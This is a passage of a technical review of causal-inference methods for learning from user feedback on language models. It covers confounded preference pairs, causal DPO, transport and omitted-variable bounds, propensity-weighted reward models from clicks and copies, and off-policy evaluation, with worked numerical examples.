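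Opposed pairs matter so much because only they show how users trade one quality against the other. A response that is better on both counts wins whatever the weights. If the score differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of opposed pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

which is 50% at ρ = 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. In the last case, only about 2,150 of the 15,000 training pairs carry this information. More data would help here, since opposed pairs are rare but not absent. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar accordingly describe the loss as a statistical problem and not a failure of identification.

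### Helpful and harmless prompts

Users did not choose prompts in the UltraFeedback experiment, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied prompt choice with HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with a helpful part and a harmless part. Labelers judged the pairs in each part only by that part's objective. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had since added synthetic labels for the other objective to each part. With both sets of labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the objective matched the type of prompt in a training set of 30,000 examples. At 100% the match is as complete as in the original data, while at 50% the objective is unrelated to the type of prompt, as it would be if prompts were assigned at random.

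They trained three reward models, again on top of a frozen Llama-3-8B. The base model takes the user's objective as an input along with the text. The multihead model first condenses the text into a list of numbers, its representation, without using the objective. It then passes the representation to one of two small networks, or heads, one that scores helpfulness and one that scores harmlessness.

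The adversarial model adds a further network that tries to guess the objective from the representation. Training rewards the guesser for being right and the rest of the model for making it fail, by minimizing

(error in predicting votes) − λ × (error in guessing the objective)

over the main model, with λ = 1. The type of prompt is easy to read off the text and, in a confounded log, nearly gives away the objective. The subtraction pushes the model to drop that information unless it helps to predict votes.

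The table gives each model's accuracy on mismatched prompts, meaning provocations judged for helpfulness and ordinary requests judged for harmlessness.

| Match between objective and prompt in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

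When the match is perfect, all three models fall just below 55%, and the adversarial model, which is the best in every other row, comes last. Its helpfulness head was never trained on a provocation, and no design can make up for that. If 10% of the examples are mismatched, the adversarial model's accuracy rises by 5.4 points and the base model's by 1.0.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say both new designs resist the confounding, but their results support this better for the adversarial part. The multihead model's lead over the base model is largest without confounding, at 2.9 points, and shrinks to 0.4 at a 90% match, so it looks like a better network in general. The adversarial part adds 0.8 points without confounding and 2.6 at a 90% match, as one would expect if it counters the confounding.

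As with the headlines, held-out data from the same log would not have revealed the problem. As the share of training prompts that match the objective rises from 50% to 100%, the adversarial model's accuracy rises from 66.3% to 68.4% on matching prompts but falls by 10 percentage points on mismatched ones.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also gave all three models each user's objective, which a real log would not provide because companies rarely know why somebody typed a prompt. The paper suggests asking users to explain their votes, inferring objectives from their history, or generating pairs of responses that differ in one chosen feature. Generating pairs this way amounts to a small experiment. It would produce the opposed pairs that ordinary logs lack, but it would not reveal the user's objective.

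### Adjusting for the objective within DPO

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, try to correct for a recorded objective while training the language model itself. They start from backdoor adjustment, the standard formula for removing the influence of a recorded confounder u:

p(L | do(x, y₁, y₂)) = Σ_u p(L | x, y₁, y₂, u) p(u)

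The notation do(x, y₁, y₂) means that the prompt and both responses are set by intervention instead of being produced by users and models. The sum weights the votes of each kind of user, u, by that kind's share of the whole population, p(u). Ordinary DPO in effect weights them by each kind's share of the people who tend to write such a prompt, so for a provocation nearly all the weight goes to people testing for harmlessness. In HH-RLHF, u is the labeler's objective, and in SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, it is one of 18 forums.

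The formula requires votes on the same kind of text under every u, but HH-RLHF has harmlessness votes on provocations and helpfulness votes on requests. To fill this gap, the algorithm of Le and colleagues takes each vote, inserts each objective into the prompt in turn, and trains the model to prefer the same winner every time. If a labeler who was testing for harmlessness preferred a refusal, the model also learns that somebody looking for help would prefer the refusal. This assumes the objective doesn't affect votes, and if that were true, the objective would not be a confounder.

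Le and colleagues report that their method agrees with the recorded preferences more often than DPO does, by 1 to 3 percentage points on HH-RLHF and 3 to 6 on SHP, for three models of up to 3 billion parameters. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that they tested on 256 pairs. If so, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, and the gains on HH-RLHF could be due to chance. The test pairs also come from the same datasets as the training pairs and have the same link between objective and prompt, so higher accuracy on them is not evidence that the method removed the confounding. The mismatched prompts of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would have been a better test.

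Another problem with the comparisons of generated answers is that Le and colleagues asked a judge model only which response was more helpful, even for provocations. In one sample, a user planning phishing scams asks whether some password-cracking software is easy to operate. The model trained with their method answers that it is, and the judge counts this as a win.

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similarly named method for recommending products that needs no recorded confounder. The researchers group the training examples into clusters by the model's internal representation of them. They treat each cluster as a separate environment, such as a season or a level of popularity, and penalize the model for behaving differently across clusters. Unlike Le and colleagues, they test on data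 chosen to differ from the training data. On Yelp data with a shift in popularity, the correct item appeared among the top ten suggestions in 1.53% of cases, compared with 1.02% for the best competing method.

Clustering can find only confounders that show up in the data. The penalty also cannot distinguish a spurious difference between clusters from a real one. In HH-RLHF, for example, the obvious clusters would be requests and provocations, which a good assistant should treat differently.

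### Carrying a result to other users and prompts

A randomized trial with assigned prompts removes the confounding, but its result still depends on who took part. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when a result from one population holds in another. Their opening example is a trial in Los Angeles whose result somebody wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the answer is the transport formula

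P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

P refers to the trial population, P* to the target population, and z to a group, here an age group. The formula weights each group's trial result by that group's share of the target population.

Suppose a developer runs a trial in which users compare a detailed and a brief answer to assigned prompts. Half of the participants are experts and half are beginners. The detailed answer is the choice of 70% of the experts and 40% of the beginners, or 55% overall. The developer now wants to launch in a country where the log shows that only 20% of users are experts. The formula combines the preference rates from the trial with the share of experts from the log to give 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.46, so most users there would prefer the brief answer.

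The groups can also be types of prompt. When users write their own prompts, z has to combine the type of user with the type of prompt, because experts will judge most of the answers to expert questions. Each combination must occur in the trial, or there is no result to reweight. For this reason, reweighting fails with a log in which objective and prompt match perfectly.

The formula corrects for differences in the mix of groups, provided that the developer records the groups and the treatment does not change who belongs to them. It does not need to correct for differences in which users would choose the treatment themselves, because the trial assigned it at random. Reweighting does not help if the same kind of user reacts differently in the two populations. For example, reweighting Chatbot Arena's 2023 voters cannot reproduce the harsher verdicts of 2024. Reweighting users also cannot correct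 for a change in the responses, such as when the target is a new model.

Weighting needs more care when groups form after the treatment. A detailed answer may make a follow-up question less likely, so a developer who groups users by whether they asked one must weight by P*(z | do(x)), the share who would ask after each kind of answer. The developer can read these shares directly from a log only if nothing else influences both the kind of answer and the follow-up.

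Pearl and Bareinboim put such judgments into the causal graph by adding a marker to every variable whose causes may work differently in the two populations. The formula is valid if, once z is fixed, no marked difference can affect the outcome. Leaving out a marker assumes that the variable's causes work the same way in both populations, and we often cannot check that assumption with the data.

Their example is a trial that records language skills instead of age. Similarly, a developer may not know which users are experts but may know which ones pay for a subscription. Suppose that paying has no effect on which answer a user prefers. In the trial, 80% of experts and 20% of beginners pay, so the detailed answer wins with 64% of subscribers and 46% of the rest. In the new country, 32% of users pay, and the formula gives 0.64 × 0.32 + 0.46 × 0.68, or about 52%.

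At least two situations could produce a 32% subscription rate. If only 20% of users are experts and people subscribe at the same rates as in the trial, the true figure is 46%, as before. If half the users are still experts but the subscription is expensive there, so that only 50% of experts and 14% of beginners pay, the true figure is 55%. The subscription records are the same in both cases, and the estimate of 52% is wrong in both.

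### Bounding the effect of what nobody recorded

In this situation a developer can still ask how wrong the estimate could be. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide the differences between two populations into those that a model can observe and those that it cannot. The unobservable part includes facts outside the text, such as who wrote or labeled it. It also includes anything in the text that gets lost when a model converts it into numbers, which would violate latent sufficiency. Weights and doubly robust estimators correct only for the observable part. Extending earlier work on causal effects, Lin and colleagues bound the remaining bias:

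|bias| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The developer can compute σ and ν from the data. σ is the typical error when predicting the outcome from the recorded variables, and ν is the root mean square of the weights, which grows as the two populations diverge. The other three factors describe the omitted variables. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that they would explain. C_D² is the proportion by which they would raise the mean squared weight. ρ measures how strongly their effect on the outcome correlates with their effect on the weights. An omitted variable biases the estimate only if it affects the outcome and differs between the populations.

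Lin and colleagues state the bound for a model's average loss, but it applies equally to the share of users who prefer an answer. In the subscription example with few experts, σ is 0.49 and ν is 1.06. A developer who knew which users were experts could also calculate that C_Y is 0.25, C_D is 0.45 and ρ is 1. The product of the five unrounded values is 0.058, which equals the difference between the estimate of 51.8% and the true 46%. A developer who didn't know could calculate only σν, which is 0.52, and would have to assume a limit on ρC_YC_D. A limit of 0.12 gives a range from 45.5% to 58%. This range includes the true share in both versions of the country, but it extends to both sides of 50%, so the developer still couldn't tell which answer most users there prefer.

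The width of the range depends on the assumed limit. To help choose the limit, Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some recorded features and measuring how strong they would have been as omitted variables. This works if the unrecorded variables are no stronger than the hidden features, which is plausible for minor traits but doubtful for something like a user's objective.

In their experiments, the best value of ρC_YC_D differed widely between tasks. They trained models to do well in the worst case that the bound allows, and compared them with models trained on an ordinary doubly robust objective. The gain was largest when they set ρC_YC_D to about 0.8 for predicting the emotional tone of sentences and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech. In both tasks, performance declined when the assumed value was too large. None of the experiments used preference pairs, so there is no comparable figure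 yet for reward models.

A developer who has some labels from the target population can find how strong the omitted variables would have to be by raising ρC_YC_D until the bound reaches the measured performance. Lin and colleagues did this for GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems that other researchers had altered. The ordinary adjusted estimate was too optimistic. The omitted variables had to be much stronger to explain the results when the alterations changed the logic of a problem than when they changed only details such as the numbers. In the subscription example, a developer could do the same with a small randomized sample of votes from the new country. The sample would also estimate the preference there directly, but with 100 users the margin of error would be about 10 points, wider than the range from the bound.

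## Clicks and ratings left by only some users

The labelers behind HH-RLHF judged every pair of responses they received, but most users of a deployed model leave no feedback. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's users are satisfied, and that 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. Then 1.6% of all users click thumbs-up and 2% click thumbs-down, so only 44% of the logged ratings (1.6/3.6) are positive.

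One missing number accounts for the whole error. Let u and d be the shares of all users who click thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and let k be the reaction rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users. The true satisfaction rate is

s = ku / (ku + d)

Here k is 5, which gives 80%. Assuming that both groups react equally often would set k to 1 and give 44%. A k of 3 gives 71%, and a k of 10 gives 89%. The log contains u and d but not k. Click logs from web search engines have a similar gap, and a small experiment can fill it.

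### Swapping search results at random

People click more on results near the top of a page, partly because they never look further down. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, treat this as selection into feedback. In their model, a click requires that the user looks at a result and then finds it worth clicking:

P(click at rank r) = p_r × P(click | user looks)

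The propensity p_r is the probability that a user looks at rank r at all. Inverse propensity weighting counts each click 1/p_r times, so the estimated loss of a new ranking system S is

loss(S) = (1/n) Σ (rank that S gives the clicked result) / p_r

The sum runs over all clicks in n searches, and r is the rank at which the user saw the clicked result. A system has a low loss if it puts relevant results near the top. The sum includes only clicks, so nobody has to decide what a missing click means.

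To measure p_r, the search engine swaps the top result with one at a randomly chosen rank before showing the page. Suppose users click the top result in 30% of searches when it stays in place and in 12% when it moves to rank 5. The swaps are random, so the drop must come from the position, and p₅/p₁ is 0.4. A click at rank 5 should therefore count 2.5 times as much as a click at rank 1. The ratios are enough, because multiplying every propensity by the same constant does not change which system has the lowest loss.

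Joachims and colleagues tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. They estimated the propensities from seven days of swaps, and the smallest was about 0.12. They then used the propensities to weight about 7,200 clicks from 21 days of ordinary, unrandomized logs, and trained a new ranker on the weighted clicks. To compare it with another ranker, they mixed results from both in a single list and counted which ranker's results drew more clicks. The new ranker beat the engine's hand-tuned ranker in 87 searches, lost in 48 and tied in 83. Against a ranker trained on the same clicks without weights, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102.

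This study used its randomized data only to measure how people read a page of results, and it used the log to judge the documents. The propensities estimated this way also apply to searches that didn't occur during the experiment, as long as people read those pages in the same way.

The method tolerates some errors. Users sometimes click on irrelevant results, but this does not change which ranker the method rates best, as long as they click on relevant results more often than irrelevant ones. In simulations, overestimating the small propensities still gave better rankings than ignoring the bias. Underestimating them could do harm, because it gives a few clicks very large weights. The weights also add noise. With few clicks, the unweighted ranker did better, although it barely improved with more data.

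The swap works because the engine controls the rank, the log records it, and, under the model's assumptions, whether users look at a result doesn't depend on what they will think of it. But chatbot users have usually read an answer before deciding whether to react, so their opinion of it can affect that decision.

### Ratings with gaps and errors

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRM*, apply propensity weights to reward models trained on clicks, copies and upvotes. They note that such feedback contains errors and that users react mainly to responses they feel strongly about. Their method adjusts the loss function to correct for the errors and uses the weights to correct for this selection.

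A loss of this kind has an explicit form in earlier work on product ratings by some of the same researchers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*. Let a be the probability that a satisfied user's rating comes out negative, and b the probability that a dissatisfied user's rating comes out positive. For a given prediction, let ℓ₁ be the loss if the user is truly satisfied and ℓ₀ the loss if not. The corrected losses for a recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down are

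ℓ̃(up) = [(1 − b)ℓ₁ − aℓ₀] / (1 − a − b)

ℓ̃(down) = [(1 − a)ℓ₀ − bℓ₁] / (1 − a − b)

If a is 10% and b is 5%, a thumbs-up counts as 1.12 satisfied users minus 0.12 dissatisfied ones, and a thumbs-down counts as 1.06 dissatisfied users minus 0.06 satisfied ones. A satisfied user gives a thumbs-up 90% of the time and a thumbs-down 10% of the time. Weighted by those frequencies, the two counts average to exactly one satisfied user, so the errors cancel out over many ratings.

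The selection weights then enter as in the search example:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ oᵢ ℓ̃ᵢ / p(xᵢ)

Here oᵢ is 1 if somebody rated response i and 0 otherwise, and p(x) is the probability of a rating for a given prompt and response x. Since a log of ratings also shows which responses nobody rated, a developer can estimate p(x) with a classifier that predicts from the text whether a response will be rated. Li and colleagues add a doubly robust version, which also predicts the loss on unrated items. It is unbiased if a and b are right and either the loss predictions or the estimates of p(x) are right.

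Li and colleagues estimate a and b by assuming that at least one case in the data is certain to be a true positive and at least one is certain to be a true negative. If 90% of ratings are positive for the best-liked answers and 5% for the least-liked, then the 10% of negative ratings for the former and the 5% of positive ratings for the latter must be errors. The estimates therefore depend on a fitted model's highest and lowest predictions, where it is least reliable. If the worst answer in the log really pleases 5% of its readers, the correction treats their honest ratings as errors.

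### Copies and clicks without negatives

For some signals, the log doesn't show who chose not to react. If a user didn't copy a response, they may have disliked it or may have had no reason to copy it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, introduces a method for this case called ImplicitRM. The method models a copy as the product of two hidden variables, Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user is satisfied and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act. A copy therefore appears only when the user is both satisfied and disposed to act.

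ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One predicts the probability of satisfaction, s(x), and the other predicts the propensity to act, t(x). For a response that nobody copied, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the user was satisfied anyway:

w = s(1 − t) / (1 − st)

If s is 0.8 and t is 0.25, w is 0.75, so the uncopied response counts as three quarters of a positive example and one quarter of a negative one. A copied response has w = 1. The satisfaction network then minimizes the usual classification loss with w in place of a label:

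loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [wᵢ log s(xᵢ) + (1 − wᵢ) log(1 − s(xᵢ))]

The propensity network minimizes the same expression, with s replaced by t and w replaced by the probability that the user was disposed to act. For a response the user did not copy, that probability is t(1 − s)/(1 − st). Training alternates between computing these probabilities from the current networks and updating the networks.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which every response already has a score: HelpSteer for helpfulness, UltraFeedback for overall quality and PKU-SafeRLHF for the severity of potential harm. They split the scores at the median into satisfied and dissatisfied, then simulated which responses users would copy. The table gives R² against the true labels on test data, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The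 baseline treats every uncopied response as bad.

| Dataset | Baseline | Best rival method | ImplicitRM, propensity network frozen | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.219 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.395 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.646 | 0.787 |

Older methods for positive-only data also achieve most of the improvement over the baseline. The advantage over the baseline was largest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback it was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users copied the response, and 0.10 when 90% did. In the study by Nam, Salawa and Chandra, Google developers gave thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns, which is far below even the 10% rate.

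Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that users often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy open conversation, however much they enjoy it. Their simulation leaves out this difference, though it motivates their method. They set the probability of acting to 0.5^(1−Y*), which is 1 for a satisfied user and 0.5 for a dissatisfied one. They then hide or reveal positive examples at random until the desired share of satisfied users has left a copy. If the formula uses the binary labels, every satisfied user has the same chance of leaving a copy, whatever the prompt, and the 0.5 has no effect on the log because dissatisfied users never leave a copy. If the formula uses the graded scores, the chance rises with the score but still doesn't differ between questions and conversation.

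ImplicitRM does worse when its propensity network is frozen. Wang, Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the propensity varies between responses. But freezing the network may also fix the propensity at the wrong level, which would hurt the predictions even if the true propensity were the same for every response.

### What the percentages measure

The best-known results of both methods come from a further step, in which the reward model is used to train a language model. Wang, Pan and colleagues report that CausalRM brought gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two collections of prompts for testing whether a model produces harmful content. These figures don't measure user satisfaction or the reward model's accuracy.

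Wang, Yang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on the same two collections. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B for 20 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF and had DeepSeek-V3.2 classify each answer as safe or unsafe. On WildGuardMix, the share of safe answers was 76.5% with the baseline reward model and 88.3% with ImplicitRM. The paper reports this increase of 11.7 percentage points as a relative gain of 15.3%. On HarmBench, the share rose from 83.8% to 92.6%, a relative gain of 10.5%.

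CausalRM has a WildGuardMix safety score of 0.865. If its 49.2% figure is also a relative gain over a baseline, that baseline scored about 0.58. In that case, ImplicitRM started from a much better baseline and reached a slightly higher score with less than a third of the percentage gain, so the percentages can't be used to rank the two methods.

The judge in the ImplicitRM tests counts a refusal as safe, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. This is a reasonable test of resistance to misuse, but it doesn't show whether the reward model learned what users like. Harmful answers are also an easy case for this kind of correction because their label depends mostly on the text, whereas the same ordinary answer can please one reader and annoy another.

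### When the opinion decides who reacts

Suppose every user in the opening example gets the same kind of answer to the same kind of question. The propensity to rate, given the text, is 3.6% for everybody. Dividing each rating by 0.036 scales thumbs-up and thumbs-down equally, so estimated satisfaction stays at 44%. The right weights are 1/0.02 for a satisfied user and 1/0.10 for a dissatisfied one, but a classifier trained on the text cannot learn them, because both kinds of user saw the same text.

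Weights that depend on the text help when the text predicts users' opinions. If bad answers annoy nearly everyone and therefore draw many ratings, a classifier can learn this pattern, and the weights will reduce those answers' influence. The weights cannot correct the bias that arises when people disagree about the same answer and one side is more likely to rate it. CausalRM says that users react when they feel strongly, which covers both situations, but a propensity defined for a given response can correct only the first.

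A better classifier would not close the gap, because thumbs ratings alone do not identify the satisfaction rate. Without an assumption about k, any rate from 1.6% to 98% fits the log.

ImplicitRM assumes that, for a given prompt and response, whether a user acts is independent of their opinion. This assumption matters less than one might expect for copies, because dissatisfied users never copy and so only the propensity of satisfied users affects the log. The harder problem is that we can learn only the product of two quantities from the log: the share of users who are satisfied and the propensity of those users to copy. A copy rate of 10% could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and an eighth of those copy, or that 20% are satisfied and half of those copy. The likelihood that ImplicitRM maximizes is the same in both cases.

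Exchanging s and t throughout the formulas also turns each network's loss into the other's, so we cannot tell from the copies which network measures satisfaction. If both networks start from the same guess, both will move toward √0.1, or about 32%, for a response with a 10% copy rate, whatever the true values are. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the probabilities of the hidden groups are correct, but the log alone does not determine those probabilities.

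The high R² values are consistent with this. The baseline's predictions are all too low, and dividing the copy rate by any propensity below 1 raises them. If satisfied users copy at the same rate everywhere, as they appear to in the simulation, responses with more copies are better, and even a wrong split between s and t can rank them correctly.

For training a model, the ranking of responses to the same prompt matters more than their absolute scores. A lower copy rate for all conversational responses does little harm, because they are compared only with one another. The harm occurs when users who like two answers to the same prompt copy them at different rates. Someone who asks how to handle a dispute with a landlord might get a finished letter or advice on whether to write one. If 50% of users like the letter and 20% of those copy it, its copy rate is 10%. If 80% like the advice and 5%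 of those copy it, its copy rate is 4%. A reward model trained on copies will favor the letter, and the log contains no data to correct this error.

### Asking a random sample of users

A company could imitate the swap experiment by making its copy button more prominent for randomly chosen users. This would measure how the button's prominence affects copying, but it would not show why people copy letters more than advice, because the company cannot turn a piece of advice into a letter without changing it. The company can, however, ask randomly chosen users for their opinions.

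Suppose the company picks 2,000 conversations at random, asks each user whether the answer was satisfactory, and everyone replies. In this sample, 80% are satisfied, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Combining this result with the log gives the missing reaction rates. In the log, 1.6% of all users give a thumbs-up, so 1.6/80, or 2%, of satisfied users react. Another 2% of all users give a thumbs-down, so 2/20, or 10%, of dissatisfied users react. The ratio k is therefore 10/2, or 5, with a range of about 4.5 to 5.6 from sampling error.

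The company no longer needs the log to estimate the overall average, but it still needs it for details. The request brings in only about 20 replies on a topic that makes up 1% of conversations, while a log of a million conversations has about 360 ratings on that topic. As in web search, the company can use the bias measured in the experiment to correct the log, in this case by counting each thumbs-up five times as much as each thumbs-down.

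This works only if k is the same for the topic as for all questions together. Suppose that 60% of users with coding questions are satisfied, and that 4% of the satisfied and 10% of the dissatisfied react. Then 37.5% of the logged reactions on coding come from satisfied users, and correcting that figure with a k of 5 gives 75%, which is 15 points too high. The correct k for coding is 10% divided by 4%, or 2.5, and the company can learn this only by asking enough users with coding questions whether they are satisfied.

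Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on ImplicitRM, propose something similar for reward models in *CleanRM*. They point out that noisy feedback alone is generally not enough to identify error rates that vary from one response to the next. This also applies to copies, since a satisfied user who copies nothing is a false negative. To solve this, they use a small set of clean labels. A network estimates the error rates a and b for each response and converts each recorded label r (0 or 1) into an estimate of the true label, (r − b)/(1 − a − b). Training adjusts these rates until the combinations of text and estimated label in the log resemble those in the clean set. The reward model then uses the same corrected loss as above.

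That comparison is sound if the clean set has the same mix of texts and opinions as the log, which a random sample of users would provide. Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels from targeted checks by experts or from repeated annotation. Checks aimed at difficult cases would give a different mix, and an expert's label would not record the opinion of the person who asked the question.

Real users often ignore such requests. Suppose that only 18% of the satisfied users and 28% of the dissatisfied ones reply. Then 20% reply overall, and 72% of them are satisfied. This is much closer to the truth than the log's 44%, because the request brings the two groups' reaction rates closer together, but it is still 8 points too low. Without an assumption about the people who didn't reply, satisfaction could be anywhere from 14% to 94%. A larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow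 this range, because its width equals the share of people who don't reply.

The company can also randomize how strongly it encourages users to reply. Suppose it offers a small payment to a randomly chosen half of the sample, and 50% of that half reply, of whom 76% are satisfied. If everyone who would reply for free would also reply for money, the payment brought in an extra 30% of users, about 79% of whom are satisfied. Users who reply only when paid are then more satisfied than those who reply for free, which suggests that those who still don't reply are more satisfied too. But this is an extrapolation. Without any assumption about the users who don't reply, overall satisfaction could still be anywhere from 38% to 88%.

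Asking users for feedback can also change the feedback they give. Some will click whatever closes the window fastest, and a paid opinion may be less considered than a spontaneous complaint. Users who left in annoyance before the question appeared can't reply. If they make up most of the people who don't reply, the responses will overstate satisfaction among all users, and offering larger payments will not reveal the bias.

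## Judging a new model from an old model's log

Even if every user rated every answer, the log would contain only the old model's answers, and a developer usually wants to know how users would rate a new model's answers. Off-policy evaluation, a technique from reinforcement learning, estimates the value of the new model (the target policy) from responses generated by the old one (the logging policy). The log consists of n prompts xᵢ, responses yᵢ sampled from the old model π₀, and ratings rᵢ. The value V(π) is the average rating that the new model π would get from the same users on the same prompts.

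### Three estimators

The direct method trains a reward model ĝ on the log and averages its predictions over responses from the new model:

V_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ E_{y∼π(·|xᵢ)}[ĝ(xᵢ, y)]

Importance weighting needs no reward model. It counts each logged rating more if the new model is more likely than the old one to write that response, and less if it is less likely:

V_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, with wᵢ = π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)

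The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weights to correct the reward model's mistakes:

V_DR = V_DM + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ[rᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ, yᵢ)]

Suppose 1,000 users ask the same question. The old model answers briefly 80% of the time and in detail 20% of the time. Brief answers satisfy 50% of users and detailed ones 70%, so the log contains 400 satisfied users among 800 and 140 among 200. The new model answers in detail 70% of the time, so it would satisfy 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 64% of users. Importance weighting multiplies each brief answer's outcome in the log by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each detailed answer's by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The resulting estimate is (400 × 0.375 + 140 × 3.5)/1,000, which is also 64%.

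Suppose the reward model predicts that detailed answers satisfy only 60% of users. The direct method then gives 57%. In the log, 140 users who got detailed answers were satisfied, but the reward model predicted 120. Each of the 20 extra users counts 3.5 times, which adds 7 points, so the doubly robust estimate is 64%.

The weights can be wrong instead. A developer who mistakenly thinks the old model answered in detail 40% of the time will use weights of 0.5 and 1.75, and importance weighting will give 44.5%. With a correct reward model, the doubly robust estimate is still 64%, because the prediction errors average zero for each kind of answer, with or without the weights.

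The general argument is as short. Let g be the true average rating of a response. With correct weights, the correction term averages g − ĝ over the new model's responses, which is exactly the error of the direct method, so the two cancel. With a correct reward model, the correction averages zero whatever the weights. If the developer uses estimated weights ŵ in place of the true w, the remaining error is

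V(π) − E[V_DR] = E_{y∼π}[(1 − ŵ/w)(g − ĝ)]

The error is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. When both mistakes from the example occur together, the error is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3.5 percentage points, and the estimate is 60.5%.

### What all three take for granted

Weighting requires overlap, and all three estimators assume unconfoundedness, meaning that, given the recorded prompt, the response a user saw is unrelated to how that user judges responses. A model that samples its response using only the recorded prompt satisfies this condition because the sampling is random. A user's objective affects both the prompt and the rating, but it does not bias the estimates if the new model will serve the same users with the same prompts.

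The assumption fails when the response depended on something the log omits, such as an assistant's memory of earlier conversations. Suppose half the users are experts, who are satisfied 80% of the time whether an answer is detailed or brief, and half are beginners, who are satisfied 40% of the time. Every model's true value is then 60%. Because its memory records who is an expert, the old model gives detailed answers to 35% of experts but only 5% of beginners. In the log, detailed answers satisfy 75% of users and brief ones 56%. All three estimators therefore put the value of a new model that gives detailed answers to 70% of each group at 69%. Double robustness does not help, because the omission biases both the weights and the reward model. The weights use the average probability of a detailed answer, 20%, instead of the true 35% for experts and 5% for beginners, and the reward model attributes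 the experts' higher satisfaction to the detailed answers.

### Logged rankings

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, adapt the three estimators to rankings. A model draws an ordered list of K responses from a pool of L candidates, and a person reorders the list by preference. The value of a policy is the probability that the first response it draws is also the person's favorite. The reward model extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to lists:

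P(a₁ is the favorite) = exp(r(x, a₁)) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, aⱼ))

This definition of value compares a model's first response only with its own other responses, so it measures how well the model orders its answers but not how good they are. With lists of two, a model that writes two excellent answers equally often scores 50%. A model that nearly always writes a poor answer, and occasionally a terrible one, scores higher.

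Under the formula, the person's favorite depends on which responses are in the list and not on their order. Bhargava and colleagues therefore weight by the probability of drawing the set S, which they call ν, and credit the target policy with the probability that it would put the favorite a* first:

V_SetIPS = (1/n) Σᵢ [ν(Sᵢ | xᵢ) / ν₀(Sᵢ | xᵢ)] × π(aᵢ* | Sᵢ, xᵢ)

Seven responses have 5,040 possible orders but form a single set, so if the person ranks the whole pool, every weight is 1.

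In simulations with seven candidates and a correct reward model, the doubly robust estimators had the smallest errors. Adding noise to the reward model's inputs made the direct method less accurate than weighting, but affected the doubly robust estimators less.

They also used 500 prompts from the public dataset Nectar, each with seven responses from popular language models. They computed each response's probability under two other models, Phi3 and Llama3, then treated Phi3 as the logging policy and evaluated mixtures of the two. Weighting by sets was the most accurate method for lists of more than two responses, and weighting by ordered lists was the least accurate at every length. The direct method did well on pairs, but mainly because preferences between the best two responses were usually close to even, so a constant guess of 50% would also have done well. The test guarantees overlap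 because its policies choose among seven fixed responses, whereas a real new model would usually write a response that isn't in the log.

### Random assignment as a source of weights

A developer can also use these estimates for training, by adjusting the policy to raise its estimated value. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, do this with data in which each reader gives a single text a numerical score. The paper predates their bound on omitted variables and instead addresses confounding by looking for data without it. Crowdsourcing platforms assign texts to annotators at random, so a reader's traits cannot affect which text they see, and the resulting dataset is a randomized experiment even if it was collected only for the labels.

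Their method, causal preference optimization (CPO), trains a language model f to maximize

(1/n) Σᵢ [P_f(Xᵢ) / P_R(Xᵢ)] Yᵢ

where Yᵢ is the reader's response to text Xᵢ and P_R is the probability that the experiment assigned that text. The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds a reward model. Since the experimenter knows P_R, the weights are correct by design, and the estimate stays unbiased even if the reward model comes from a confounded log. The log can then contribute its size and the experiment its lack of bias.

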